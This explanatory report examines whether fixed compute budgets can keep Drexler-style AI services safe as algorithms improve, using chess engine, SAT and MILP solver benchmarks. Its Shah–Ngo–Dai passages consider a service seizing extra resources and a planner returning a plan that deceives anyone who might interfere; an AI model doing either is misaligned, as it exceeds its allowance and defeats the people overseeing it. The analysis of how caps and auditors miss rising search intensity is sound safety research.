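# Algorithmic efficiency growth and fixed compute budgets as safety bounds on AI services

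## What a resource bound on an AI service is meant to hold steady

Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a method gets from a given amount of computation. It rises as researchers find better methods, and it can rise without new hardware, since a new program may outperform an old one on the same computer. Some AI safety proposals would make an AI system safer with a resource cap, a fixed upper limit on the operations, time, hardware, tokens or money it may use. If methods improve and the cap stays the same, the system can do more within it.

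Resource limits play a large part in the AI services model, which Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The model describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which performs a task for a person or another program, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or designing an engine part. Some services develop other services, so the collection can take on new tasks even though no single service can do everything. Drexler offered this model as an alternative to a common picture of advanced AI, in which a single general agent pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to pursue them better.

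Drexler writes that services typically aim at "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, used this to define a service as an AI system that performs some task within limits on its results, resources and time. Neither wording limits how much the system knows or how well it performs. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal of history, psychology and chemistry, but it would still count as a service because its task ends when the text is translated.

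Resource bounds are meant to prevent a problem that Drexler credits Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, with pointing out in a conversation around 1990. Minsky observed that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could be served by a subgoal of enormous scope, such as converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. "Best possible" contains no instruction to stop, whereas a request for a good move within two minutes on one machine limits both the time and the hardware used.

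### How a limit on computation is supposed to help

Drexler argues that more optimization can reduce risk when an AI's task is bounded. Writers on AI risk have often treated strong optimization as dangerous in itself, but he thinks that worry applies to open-ended objectives pursued with weak limits on resources.

He starts from ordinary engineering, where fitting a machine closely to one job removes what it would need for another. A race car cannot carry a load of passengers, and a bus will never set a land speed record. An efficient translation program likewise has no route-planning ability, since that would take up memory and processing time without improving its translations. A developer who optimizes to save such resources will therefore leave out off-task abilities.

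Drexler argues that stronger optimization tends to reduce unwanted consequences if two further conditions hold. The objective must be bounded in space, time and scope, and the measure of success must penalize both resource use and side effects that people care about. Remote and long-term effects then do not raise the system's score, and off-task activity lowers it.

If developers penalize computation heavily enough, optimization limits a system's inputs, the size of its model, and its room for off-task inference, modelling and planning. The penalty need not match the market price of computation. Developers can choose it to shape the system, so a company with idle processors might still penalize its planner heavily for each second of planning. Drexler hopes this will protect against perverse plans, which satisfy a badly stated goal through some unexpected mechanism with surprising side effects.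 A system has to work out such a plan, and doing so may take too much computation or need resources that the developers left out for efficiency. He adds that this could prevent risks nobody has thought of, since developers can limit off-task planning without listing the bad plans.

Competition is also supposed to keep AI systems on task. Competing systems must deliver results with limited time and resources, and pressure to reduce model size, training time and running costs tends to exclude investment in anything off-task. A component might still perform tasks its developers don't know about, but Drexler expects that such tasks "will not be both costly and irrelevant to external objectives." He also says that the parts of a well-optimized development system will have no spare time to think about world domination.

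Drexler bases this argument on engineering practice and relies more on analogy than on measurement. It seems reasonable as far as it goes, since developers do strip out what they have to pay for and do not need. But the argument depends heavily on the word "costly". Drexler treats computation as costly at each step but never specifies how much planning a unit of computation makes possible. Anyone who relies on the budget to keep planning modest must also assume that a bounded budget means bounded optimization within the task, a premise the argument leaves implicit.

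The premise is true for a given program at a given time, since a program with a budget of a thousand steps takes at most a thousand steps. Over several years, it holds only if each step continues to perform about the same amount of search, and Drexler's own account of optimization gives a reason to doubt that. He says that optimizing a system typically reduces its resource consumption, increases its throughput and improves the quality of its results. A developer who keeps the budget fixed can use all of these gains to get better results.

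The premise matters most for perverse plans. Many of the plans people worry about are on-task, in that they score well on the stated objective but by a route the client would have vetoed. Pressure against off-task thinking does not remove such plans, because finding high-scoring plans is the system's job. Limited search would keep the system from finding them, but better algorithms loosen that limit.

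Besides resource budgets, Drexler wants predictive models of human approval to screen proposals, rival systems to criticize them, and limits on the information a system receives. Information limits are less vulnerable to better algorithms. A system can infer more than it is given, but as Drexler observes, no amount of inference will recover a Wikipedia article from language-free knowledge of physics.

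### Whether a service would take more than its share

The argument so far has assumed that the service stays within its budget. Shah argues that a service working on a bounded task should not adopt subgoals such as seeking power or resources, because it will not run a long-term planning process. He makes an exception for subgoals that help with the task before the service reaches its bound.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, questioned this exception in an online exchange with Shah. Shah had said that a service can be approximately rational in the economist's sense, choosing whatever does best by some bounded measure of value. Ngo asked whether such a service would seize many more resources if it could use them to do better by that measure. He argued that a service that would not do so is not rational with respect to the measure, while one that would seems unsafe. He also could not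 see how a service that seized those resources would still meet Drexler's condition of bounded resources.

Shah answered that it would. He said the hope is that the service has no way to seize large amounts of resources and use them productively within the bound. He specified that he meant a bound on time (a finite horizon), not on how much value the service could achieve.

On Shah's account, the service keeps to modest resources because it has no time to do otherwise, so the deadline provides the restraint that seemed to come from the resource limit. Whether an hour is too short to acquire a rack of servers and profit from it depends on how quickly the service can find and carry out a plan. A slow planner may need the whole hour to find the first step, while one with better algorithms may have fifty minutes left over. Shah's hope might well be correct for the systems of a particular year,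 but it would need checking again as planners improved.

An operator can also enforce a cap from outside, with a scheduler that stops the program once it uses up its allowance. This partly answers Ngo's objection, provided the service cannot get around the scheduler or obtain computation elsewhere. It does not solve the problem of efficiency, because a service can stay within its cap and still search much harder than it did when the cap was set, if its algorithms improve.

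Limiting a planning service's resources also does not limit what its plans would do. In the discussion under Shah's summary, the commenter Wei Dai asked why a service told to cure cancer could not return a plan that causes human extinction and includes deceiving anyone who might interfere. The service would have used bounded resources, finished on time and produced a document. Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would then belong to the plan, not the service. He felt that this made them easier to find and fix, because people can read a plan and can ask for one that interprets their request sensibly, but he admitted that he could not really say why. Dai was imagining someone in a hurry who had removed the human-readable part and fed the plans directly to a machine. In that case, safety depends a good deal on how far the planner searched before choosing a plan.

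### Search intensity, raw compute and effective compute

Search intensity is how hard a system searches within a task: how many candidate solutions it considers, and how good those candidates are. It differs from capability, which is what the system can achieve. A system that has learned to recognize the right answer may be very capable with almost no search, and a weak system may consider millions of candidates and still fail. Search intensity also differs from breadth of task. A chess program can search extensively within one game, while a translator with wide knowledge of the world may consider only a few renderings of each sentence.

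The search is easy to see in engineering design. The design service that Drexler describes has a generate-and-test loop at its core. The system formulates a candidate design, simulates it, scores it against the objectives and constraints, and tries again. Running the loop more times, or starting it from better candidates, raises the search intensity without changing the task.

Suppose a planner generates and scores candidate plans under a cap of one trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per task. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the usual unit of computation. Generating and scoring one plan takes a billion FLOP, so the cap allows 1,000 plans. If a researcher then finds a way to generate and score plans equally well with half the operations, the same cap allows 2,000.

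The raw compute, meaning the operations actually performed, has not changed. It was a trillion FLOP before and it is a trillion FLOP now. The effective compute has doubled. Effective compute is the raw compute that a fixed reference algorithm would need to match a system's performance, and if the old planner serves as the reference, it would need two trillion FLOP to get through 2,000 plans. The factor by which the compute needed for a fixed result falls in a year is the efficiency multiplier. If *R* is the raw compute under the cap and *m* is a constant multiplier, then after *t* years of upgrades the effective compute is

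*E* = *R* × *m*^*t*

With *R* fixed, everything depends on *m*, which differs a good deal from one field to another.

If the operator capped the number of plans directly, more efficient scoring would no longer intensify the search, but better candidates still would. Suppose the old planner proposed plans more or less blindly, so that only one in ten satisfied the basic constraints, and an improved planner proposes only plans that do. A thousand plans from the new planner contain as many usable candidates as ten thousand from the old. Search intensity can therefore rise under the same cap, so its definition has to include the quality of the candidates as well as their number.

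The number of candidates matters for safety because a larger search is more likely to include a plan that is perverse in the sense above, scoring very well for reasons the client would hate. If one plan in 10,000 is perverse and each candidate is an independent draw, the chance of at least one perverse plan among *N* candidates is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*N*, or about 10 percent for 1,000 candidates and 18 percent for 2,000. These numbers are made up and the model is crude. More search also finds better legitimate plans, and whether a perverse one wins depends on how closely the score tracks what the client wants. Still, if a safety case relies on the planner being unlikely to find a perverse plan, an unmonitored halving of the compute needed per candidate has nearly doubled the chance that it will find one.

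Drexler often prefers a penalty on computation to a hard cap, but a penalty has much the same weakness. Let *V*(*N*) be the value of the best plan among *N* candidates, *c* the compute used per candidate, and λ the weight the developer puts on compute. A planner that maximizes value minus weighted compute stops searching when the value added by one more candidate falls to the penalty for it, at *V*′(*N*) = λ*c*. If value grows with the logarithm of *N*, the planner stops at *N* = 1/(λ*c*), so halving *c* doubles the search and leaves total compute unchanged. If returns diminish faster than that, the planner searches somewhat more and uses less compute in total. To hold the search at its old level in this model, the developer would have to double λ whenever *c* halved. Drexler's remark that the weight need not follow market costs allows for this adjustment, but someone would have to keep making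 it as efficiency improved.

### The units in which people write caps

Caps can be written in several units, and each leaves something different free to vary. A cap in FLOP limits the number of operations, so faster chips do not loosen it. A cap in seconds leaves open how fast the chips are and how many work in parallel. A cap in chips fixes the hardware but not how long it runs, unless a time limit is added. A cap in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, limits how much text the model handles, but the computation behind each token and how the model uses that computation vary between models. A cap in money loosens when hardware gets cheaper and also when algorithms improve.

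None of the five holds the algorithm constant. A cap on each task, in whatever unit, also does not limit the number of tasks. A planner that examines 1,000 plans per request examines a million over 1,000 requests, and a client can choose the best of the results.

### Frozen services and upgraded ones

Better algorithms make no difference to a frozen service, one whose weights (the numerical parameters it acquired in training), code, prompts and tools all stay unchanged. If the trillion-FLOP planner is frozen, it will still examine 1,000 plans ten years from now, however good other planners have become. Drexler points out that freezing is natural for software, since each released version of an AI system can be a fixed, stable object, separate from the learning process that produced it. The unit of the cap still matters, because under a cap in seconds or dollars even a frozen planner examines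 more plans when it moves to faster or cheaper chips.

Freezing the program may not be enough to hold search intensity steady. Shah objected that Drexler's separation of learning from performance does not address the usual worry about trained agents, which concerns systems that keep learning or planning while in use, for instance because a fixed program has access to an external memory. The design service in Drexler's own example stores new designs in a shared library so that later work can build on them. As the library fills, each search starts from better candidates, so search intensity can rise with no change to the program or the budget. To keep it steady, an operator also has to freeze or clear the memory. Drexler notes that digital systems allow this, because their memory is physically distinct and a developer can keep the performance of one task separate from what accumulates over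 many.

In the services model, though, a service stays frozen only until its next upgrade. Drexler expects developers to gather data from many running copies of a service, feed it to a central development process, and test and release an improved version. He describes AI systems, including those that design other systems, as stable, task-focused components "subject to upgrade based on aggregated application experience." A service does not have to improve itself, because other services have that task. This arrangement is attractive partly because it avoids the need for a self-modifying agent. It also means that a typical service goes through a series of versions, each with better algorithms than the last.

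Drexler says that developers can devote far more information, computation and time to developing a service than the service typically needs for its task. A development service might search for months for a good way of proposing plans, which the planner can then use with almost no additional resources. The cap on the planner's resources does not cover that earlier search.

Drexler's description of the development task assumes a fixed budget. To show that optimizing a service is itself a bounded task, he describes it as work that must fit a system to one task "using given machine resources" and finish reasonably soon. A development service that does this well gets more performance from the same resources, so an unchanged cap comes to allow more search as a normal result of development, without anyone evading the cap or making a mistake. If each yearly release of the planner halves the computation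 needed per candidate plan, the fifth release examines 32,000 plans where the original examined 1,000, and in the toy calculation above the chance of meeting at least one perverse plan rises from about 10 percent to about 96 percent. An auditor who checked only the operation count would see no change, because each task would still use a trillion FLOP.

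## Chess engines on a fixed clock and processor

Computer chess has a long record of algorithms changing under fixed compute budgets. Games are timed and old programs are still available, so a tester can play an engine from 2013 against one from 2021 on the same processor. Both engines follow the same rules and pursue the same goal, and because that goal is exactly defined, searching harder leads to better chess without the risk of perverse plans. Chess can therefore show how fast search intensifies under a compute cap, but not how much harm the extra search might do in a task with a badly stated goal.

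Testers rate engines on the Elo scale, which turns a difference in rating into an expected score. An engine rated 100 points higher than its opponent should score about 64 percent, counting a draw as half a point.

### How better pruning buys depth

An engine looks ahead by building a tree of its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. An evaluation function scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and the engine works backwards from those scores on the assumption that each side picks the move that is best for it. The depth of the search is the number of half-moves it looks ahead, a half-move being one move by one player. If the engine considers *b* moves at every step and looks *d* half-moves ahead, the number of positions it examines is roughly

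*N* = *b*^*d*

If the engine skips no moves, *b* is the number of legal moves, which averages about 35 to 38 according to the Chess Programming Wiki. With 35 moves at each step, a search four half-moves deep covers 1.5 million positions and a search five deep covers 52 million, so brute-force search quickly becomes impractical as depth increases.

Real engines skip most of the tree. They drop branches that look poor (pruning), search doubtful branches less deeply (reductions), and follow important moves such as checks further (extensions). Stockfish, a free, volunteer-developed engine that has dominated computer chess for years, uses these methods very aggressively. Its effective branching factor is the value of *b* that makes the formula match the number of positions it examined. The Stockfish team's FAQ puts this factor at about 1.5 for deep searches by version 15.1, which discards more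 than 90 percent of the moves.

Solving the formula for depth gives *d* = ln *N* / ln *b*, so at a fixed number of positions a smaller *b* means a deeper search. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of test results from the engine's developers, has counts that show the size of the effect. With a cap of 6.3 million positions, Stockfish 10 (2018) completes depth 21 from the opening position, with an effective branching factor of about 2.08. Stockfish 17 (2024) has a factor of about 1.69 and reaches depth 30, nine half-moves further ahead.

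The saving also grows with depth. Version 10 needs about 7 times as many positions as version 17 to reach depth 20, 21 times as many to reach depth 30, and 338 times as many to reach depth 49. If the two branching factors are *b*₁ and *b*₂, the saving at depth *d* is (*b*₁/*b*₂)^*d*, so a branching factor only 11 percent lower is enough to produce the 338-fold saving at depth 49. This is a scale-dependent improvement, an algorithmic change whose saving grows with the amount of compute used. A regulator who measured the gain on short searches would underestimate it for long ones.

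These counts come from a single search of one position, and depth means something different in each version. A program that prunes more reaches depth 30 sooner partly because it examines fewer positions. According to the FAQ, Stockfish misses some short checkmates that a full search would find at a lower depth. Measuring how much better the new search is requires playing the programs against each other.

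### Halving one program's budget

Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, kept the program fixed and varied its budget. He used Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, and started from its rating of 3302 on a public rating list. That rating was for 15 minutes per 40 moves on an old desktop processor, which works out at 17.5 million positions per move. He then played the program against a copy of itself with half the time, played that copy against another with half of that copy's time, and continued through twelve halvings.

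| Positions per move | Elo | Lost in this halving |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 | |
| 8,738,000 | 3288 | 14 |
| 4,369,000 | 3268 | 20 |
| 2,185,000 | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 | 35 |
| 546,000 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34,000 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

The engine lost 14 points when its budget was first halved and 335 at the last halving. The first four halvings cut the budget to a sixteenth but lowered the score by only 97 points, while the last four lowered it by 899. An operator who tried to limit this engine by cutting its budget to a sixteenth would therefore have weakened it very little when starting from the top of the table, but a great deal when starting from further down.

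The steps are uneven because Hippke played only 100 games per pairing at first, going up to 1,000 in the second half. The Stockfish FAQ recommends tens of thousands of games for measuring differences between strong engines, so the figure of 14 is rough. Draws also flatten the top of the curve. Strong engines draw almost every game from a balanced opening, and a match full of draws yields a small Elo difference even when one side clearly plays better. Some of the apparent diminishing returns to compute may therefore be due to the high draw rate.

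The general pattern holds in larger tests. In older matches listed in *Useful data*, eight times the thinking time added 218 points in games of about a minute per side. In games of about ten seconds per side, it added roughly 390, the sum of two gaps that the team measured separately. The point at which returns start to fall depends on the engine. Hippke told commenters that chess forums usually quote 70 points per doubling, and that gains fell below this beyond about one million positions per move for Stockfish 8, but only beyond four million for an older engine, Houdini 3.

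Hippke also matched the budgets to the home computers of each year. He estimates that Stockfish 8, running on a good home computer from 1997, would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat Kasparov that year, and home-computer programs did not reach his level until about 2006. If someone had limited chess programs to one 1997 home computer, assuming this kept them below the champion's level, better software would eventually have made that assumption false. The dates are approximate because Hippke simulated old machines by cutting the thinking time on a new one, and he allows that his matching of speeds to years could be off by a factor of a few.

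### An old program against a new one

In his second experiment, reported in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke gave Stockfish 3, from 2013, more and more time until it played as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35.

With Stockfish 3 as the reference algorithm, the new version's effective compute is 32 times its raw compute. This is five doublings in eight years, or one every 19 months. The efficiency multiplier *m* is therefore 32^(1/8), or about 1.54 a year. Over the same period, processors costing under 1,000 dollars went from 10 million to 78 million Stockfish positions per second, a factor of about 8. Hardware speed therefore doubled every 32 months, more slowly than the algorithms improved.

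When a cap is set in seconds, gains from software and hardware multiply. An operator who kept the same machine and time limit from 2013 to 2021 but installed each new release would have ended up with 32 times the effective compute. One who also replaced the processor would have ended up with about 256 times the original effective compute under the same time limit, equivalent to doubling every year.

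Hippke played only blitz, at 30 seconds per game or less. He strongly assumed that the result would hold for longer games, but he invited others to check. He also found that matches between versions of one engine exaggerate progress. The Stockfish team's matches put version 13 ahead of version 3 by 631 points, while a rating list with many different engines put the gap at 379. With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points, which is half of the smaller gap and 30 percent of the larger one. Hippke therefore attributed 50 to 70 percent of the progress to algorithms.

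This problem affects the factor of 32 less than it affects the ratings. The factor comes from finding the handicap at which two programs play evenly, and a rating difference of zero is zero on any scale. The Stockfish developers prefer time handicaps for the same reason.

The Stockfish team's later tests also bear on the blitz caveat. In announcing version 17, the team said it could analyse games at least 6 times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. That matches the team's tests in ten-second games, where version 14 needed about 6 times as long to keep level. For one-minute games, however, *Useful data* gives a figure of 16 times. The largest time advantage version 14 had in the listed matches was eightfold, and version 17 still won, so the figure of 16 looks like a fairly short extrapolation.

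Versions 14 and 17 came out a little over three years apart, so a factor of 6 means a doubling about every 15 months, and a factor of 16 means one about every 10 months. The larger factor is expected from the branching-factor argument, since longer games allow deeper searches, which gain more from a lower *b*. If the earlier versions behaved the same way, Hippke's 32 is probably too low for longer games, but nobody seems to have run that match.

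The Stockfish team claims that version 18, released in 2026, gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, and that version 19, released later the same year, gained up to 44 over version 18. The team lists similar gains for earlier releases, with 36 points for version 15 over version 14 and up to 50 for version 16 over version 15. All of these figures come from matches between versions, so they are likely to overstate the improvement against other opponents, and adding them together would compound the error. They are also hard to convert into compute, because the Elo value of doubling compute depends on the length of the games and the choice of openings. With a minute each on the clock, versions 14 and 17 differ by 164 points when games start from one set of openings and by 72 when they start from another.

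Hippke's table covers a single program. At the flat end of that program's curve, doubling the budget adds only 14 points, so the program seems to be near its limit, but a new program has its own curve. In one-minute games, version 14 could not catch version 17 even with eight times the time. A safety case that rests on diminishing returns therefore has to show that they apply to the next version too.

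### Fewer positions, better moves

So far, "harder search" has mostly meant searching deeper with the same number of positions. In August 2020 the Stockfish team changed how the engine scores each position. Earlier versions used rules that chess experts had written by hand. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced a small neural network for scoring instead. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network". It is efficient to update because a typical chess move changes only part of the calculation.

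Even so, the network took longer per position than the handwritten rules. The chess site Lichess, which offers free Stockfish analysis, had to reset its budgets when it adopted the new version. Its developers found that Stockfish searched 2.25 million positions with the network in the time it took to search 4 million without it, 44 percent fewer. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reported that speed fell by about half, to a little over 50 million positions per second.

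The network version searched fewer positions per second but played better. It finished 93 points ahead in 60,000 test games at ten seconds per side, and 89 points ahead in 40,000 games at twenty seconds per side with eight processor threads. An auditor who measured search intensity in positions per second would have recorded a large drop in the month when the engine made one of its biggest advances.

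If eight times the thinking time is worth 390 points in ten-second games, a gain of 93 points is equivalent to about 1.6 times the thinking time. The engine made that gain while examining only 56% as many positions, so each position contributed as much to playing strength as nearly three had before. This is a rough estimate, because the 390-point figure comes from older versions and other openings.

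The improvement came from computation the team had done beforehand. To make a training set, developers take millions of positions, have an engine search each one to a moderate depth, and record the resulting score. They then train the network to predict that score from the position alone. Suppose a knight can attack the king and queen at once in three half-moves. A handwritten evaluation that counts pieces does not detect this threat, but a search finds it and lowers the position's score. After training on enough examples, the network gives such positions lower scores without trying any moves.

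When the engine later searches 20 half-moves ahead, the scores at the ends of its branches already reflect some of what lies beyond. The search performs in part like a deeper one, and whoever produced the training data did the computation for the extra depth. A per-move cap does not limit that computation, just as a cap on Drexler's planning service does not limit the months that a development service spends improving it.

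Later versions of Stockfish also store the results of another engine's search. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. It learned by playing against itself, using a tree search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone, then training the network on the results. Stockfish 18's evaluation was trained on over 100 billion positions with Leela's assessments, and Stockfish 19's on hundreds of billions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Stockfish runs on ordinary processors, while Leela needs graphics chips to play well, so this training lets a program on a modest machine use the results of one that needs much more computing power.

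### Playing without search

To test how much of a search an evaluation can store, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind removed search at play time in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. Scoring the resulting 15.3 billion moves would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days, or 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the scores.

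The network scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It never considers the opponent's reply as a separate step. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which the researchers described as grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 test puzzles, compared with 95.6 percent for AlphaZero with search. It had not memorized the answers, since only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data.

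A LessWrong post, *Skepticism About DeepMind's Grandmaster-Level Chess*, objected to the rating, pointing out that Lichess ratings run higher than official ones, perhaps by 200 to 300 points, and that the network's rating against other programs was only 2299. The post's author also wondered what sort of people choose to challenge a bot. One of the researchers replied that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of its 365 games so far, and the author withdrew much of the criticism.

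The gap between the ratings of 2895 and 2299 remains unexplained. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that it may arise because humans resign lost positions while programs play on, the two pools' ratings are hard to compare, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The claim of "no search" also has a small exception. In overwhelmingly won positions, the network tended to wander between several winning plans, so the researchers had Stockfish choose among its top moves. None of this matters much to the question about caps, since even a player well short of grandmaster strength would be remarkable at a search depth of one.

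Search during play still helps a great deal. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, their network scored 2299, while the Stockfish setting it was trained on scored 2711. Adding search raised the score of AlphaZero's evaluation network from 1992 to 2470 and Leela's from 2418 to 2858. The researchers concluded that a network could not yet copy Stockfish perfectly, and they think a network trained in this way is unlikely to play much better than the engine it learned from. That limit applies to the network by itself. A developer can combine the trained network with search, which gives stronger play than either alone, and use the results to train the next network. AlphaZero and Leela improve by repeating much the same cycle.

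The Leela Chess Zero team responded to DeepMind in *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), which tested the team's latest networks without search on 1,000 difficult puzzles. They solved a larger share than DeepMind's network had. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) then compared their own network with DeepMind's. Their network, which represents the geometry of the chessboard more flexibly, had a rating of 2347 using 12.8 billion FLOP per move, while DeepMind's had a rating of 2299 using 427 billion.

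That is a more than thirtyfold reduction in compute at slightly greater strength. Most of the reduction comes from making fewer evaluations per move. DeepMind's player evaluates every legal move, about 20 on the paper's estimate, while Monroe and Chalmers had their network name a move in a single evaluation. When both players score every legal move, the reduction is about 1.7-fold and the new network is 86 points stronger. The thirtyfold figure is the relevant one for a cap in FLOP, because the cap covers all the computation used to choose a move. A FLOP cap can therefore become much less restrictive even for a player that does no tree search.

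A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that a player without a search tree gets no better with more thinking time, so the grandmaster claim should be about blitz. Halving its clock likewise does not weaken it, as long as it still has time for one evaluation. A cap on the number of positions restricts it even less, because it needs only one position per move and would meet any cap that allowed play at all.

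The number of positions a chess program examines can be a poor guide to how well it judges a game, as an example from Monroe and Chalmers shows. In a tournament game against Stockfish, Leela reached a losing position and built a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the opponent cannot break through. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still assessed the game as almost certainly won for its own side. Monroe and Chalmers' largest network evaluated the position only once, put the chance of a draw at 76 percent, and picked the only move that held the draw. The game ended in a draw. Monroe and Chalmers chose this position because it suits their network, and Stockfish is much better at many others.

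A network that plays this well in one pass might have learned a very large number of patterns, or it might carry out something like a search internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found signs of the second in Leela's network. They collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, then altered the network's internal activity one square at a time. Its play suffered far more when they disturbed the square where the player would move after the opponent's reply, two half-moves ahead, than when they disturbed other squares. A simple probe trained on the network's internal activity predicted that future move 92 percent of the time.

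Jenner and colleagues used puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely, and they do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the look-ahead varies considerably with the position but can extend to seven moves and cover more than one line of play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned preferences for certain moves can override what the look-ahead finds.

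If these findings are right, training has moved some of the search inside the evaluation, where counting positions misses it. A cap in FLOP still covers that search because the network performs a fixed number of operations per pass, and freezing the network keeps its look-ahead from changing. A cap on positions would count one per move for Leela's network and millions for the Stockfish 8 in Hippke's table, though some people might prefer it because it doesn't depend on processor speed.

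## Solvers, factoring and ciphers: budgets that lost their meaning and budgets that kept it

Hippke's comparison of old and new Stockfish implies that a fixed compute budget for chess provided about 54 percent more effective compute each year. Chess is one game with unusually devoted programmers, so other kinds of search may have improved faster, more slowly or not at all. This section covers solvers because their work is much closer to planning and design. It also covers ciphers as a contrast, because their designers try to make sure that the search for a key never gets easier.

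### What solvers do

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a set of conditions on true-or-false variables and looks for values that meet all of them, or proves that none exist. In a hospital rota, one variable might stand for "Anna works on Monday night", and one condition might be that Anna or Ben works that night. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 combinations, too many to try one by one. The solvers of the early 1990s picked a value for one variable, worked out which other values that choice forced, and backed up when they hit a contradiction. In the late 1990s programmers added clause learning. After a contradiction, the solver works out which of its choices clashed and records a new condition forbidding that combination, which can help it avoid many other dead ends.

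A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver chooses quantities, some of which must be whole numbers, to minimize a cost or maximize a return within stated limits. A haulage firm might use one to decide how many trucks to keep at each depot. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which leaves a much easier problem called a linear program (LP). If the LP solution puts 2.6 trucks at one depot, the solver splits the problem into a case with at most two trucks there and a case with at least three, and repeats the process in each. No plan within a case can cost less than that case's LP solution, so the solver can discard the case if it already has a cheaper whole-number plan. Each case is a node in a search tree, and the method is called branch and bound.

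HEP Journals' *An Overview of Mathematical Programming Solvers* (2026) lists manufacturing, transportation, energy and logistics among the fields that use solvers for planning, assignment and scheduling. A solver with a time limit is therefore already close to what Drexler means by a service. It can also return perverse plans. If a hospital asks for the cheapest rota and forgets to require a doctor at night, the solver will schedule no doctors at night.

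### New programs on old computers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared two decades of progress in software and hardware. They ran three old and three modern SAT solvers on both a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 test problems.

| Solver | Problems solved on 1999 computer | Problems solved on 2019 computer |
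|---|---:|---:|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| At least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

An operator who kept the 1999 computer and the 15-minute limit but switched to the new solvers would have gone from 87 solved problems to 124. Keeping the old solvers and buying the 2019 computer would have given the same result. Individually, the new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new one, and Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

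On the 2019 machine, switching to the new solvers added 74 problems instead of 37, and it would probably have added more if the test set had contained more than 200 problems. As with Stockfish's pruning, the newer method seems to gain more from a larger budget. The numbers depend on the test set, which Fichte and colleagues chose to be hard enough for modern solvers but still within reach of old ones. They warn that other problems and solvers might give different results.

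MapleSat19 solved the most problems on the 2019 machine and the fewest of the three new solvers on the 1999 machine. Fichte and colleagues are not sure why, but they suspect that its developers tuned it heavily for modern hardware. They decided against inviting others to repeat the contest, partly because developers would then optimize their solvers for the old machine. Developers would do the same under a real hardware cap, so the 1999 column may underestimate how much software can do on a machine when developers have a reason to optimize for it.

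The experiment also included solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who implemented several generations of methods in a uniform style, without hardware tricks. On the 2019 machine, with the same 15-minute limit, his plain backtracking solver solved 4 of the 200 problems, while his solver with clause learning solved 98.

### How large the speed-up is depends on who measures it

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, made a similar comparison for LP and MILP. They ran commercial solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern desktop processor. For each problem, they compared the time of the fastest old solver with that of the fastest new one, reasoning that a user would pick the best tool available. To measure hardware separately, they ran an old program on a Pentium III and on the modern machine, and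 found the modern machine about 20 times faster.

On problems that both generations could solve within a day, the new solvers were about 9 times faster for LPs and about 50 times faster for MILPs. With the hardware gains included, the speedups were about 180 times and 1,000 times. The software gains alone correspond to efficiency multipliers of 1.12 and 1.22 a year, well below the 1.54 for Stockfish. Part of the software gain probably comes from using more of the processor, since the new solvers could run on up to eight cores and most of the old ones on only one, so a cap on operations would have loosened by less than these multipliers imply.

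The factor of 50 comes from only 105 of 339 MILP problems, because the old solvers could not solve most of the rest. One standard collection of 240 problems includes 149 that no old solver could finish within 24 hours, even on the modern machine. The new solvers finished these in an average of 104 seconds. Koch and colleagues do not calculate a speed-up from this, since nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed.

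They show how easy it is to produce a big number by ignoring that problem. For the same programs, counting each unsolved problem as finished at the time limit gives an average speed-up of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Counting each failure as ten times the limit raises the 24-hour figure to 1,647.

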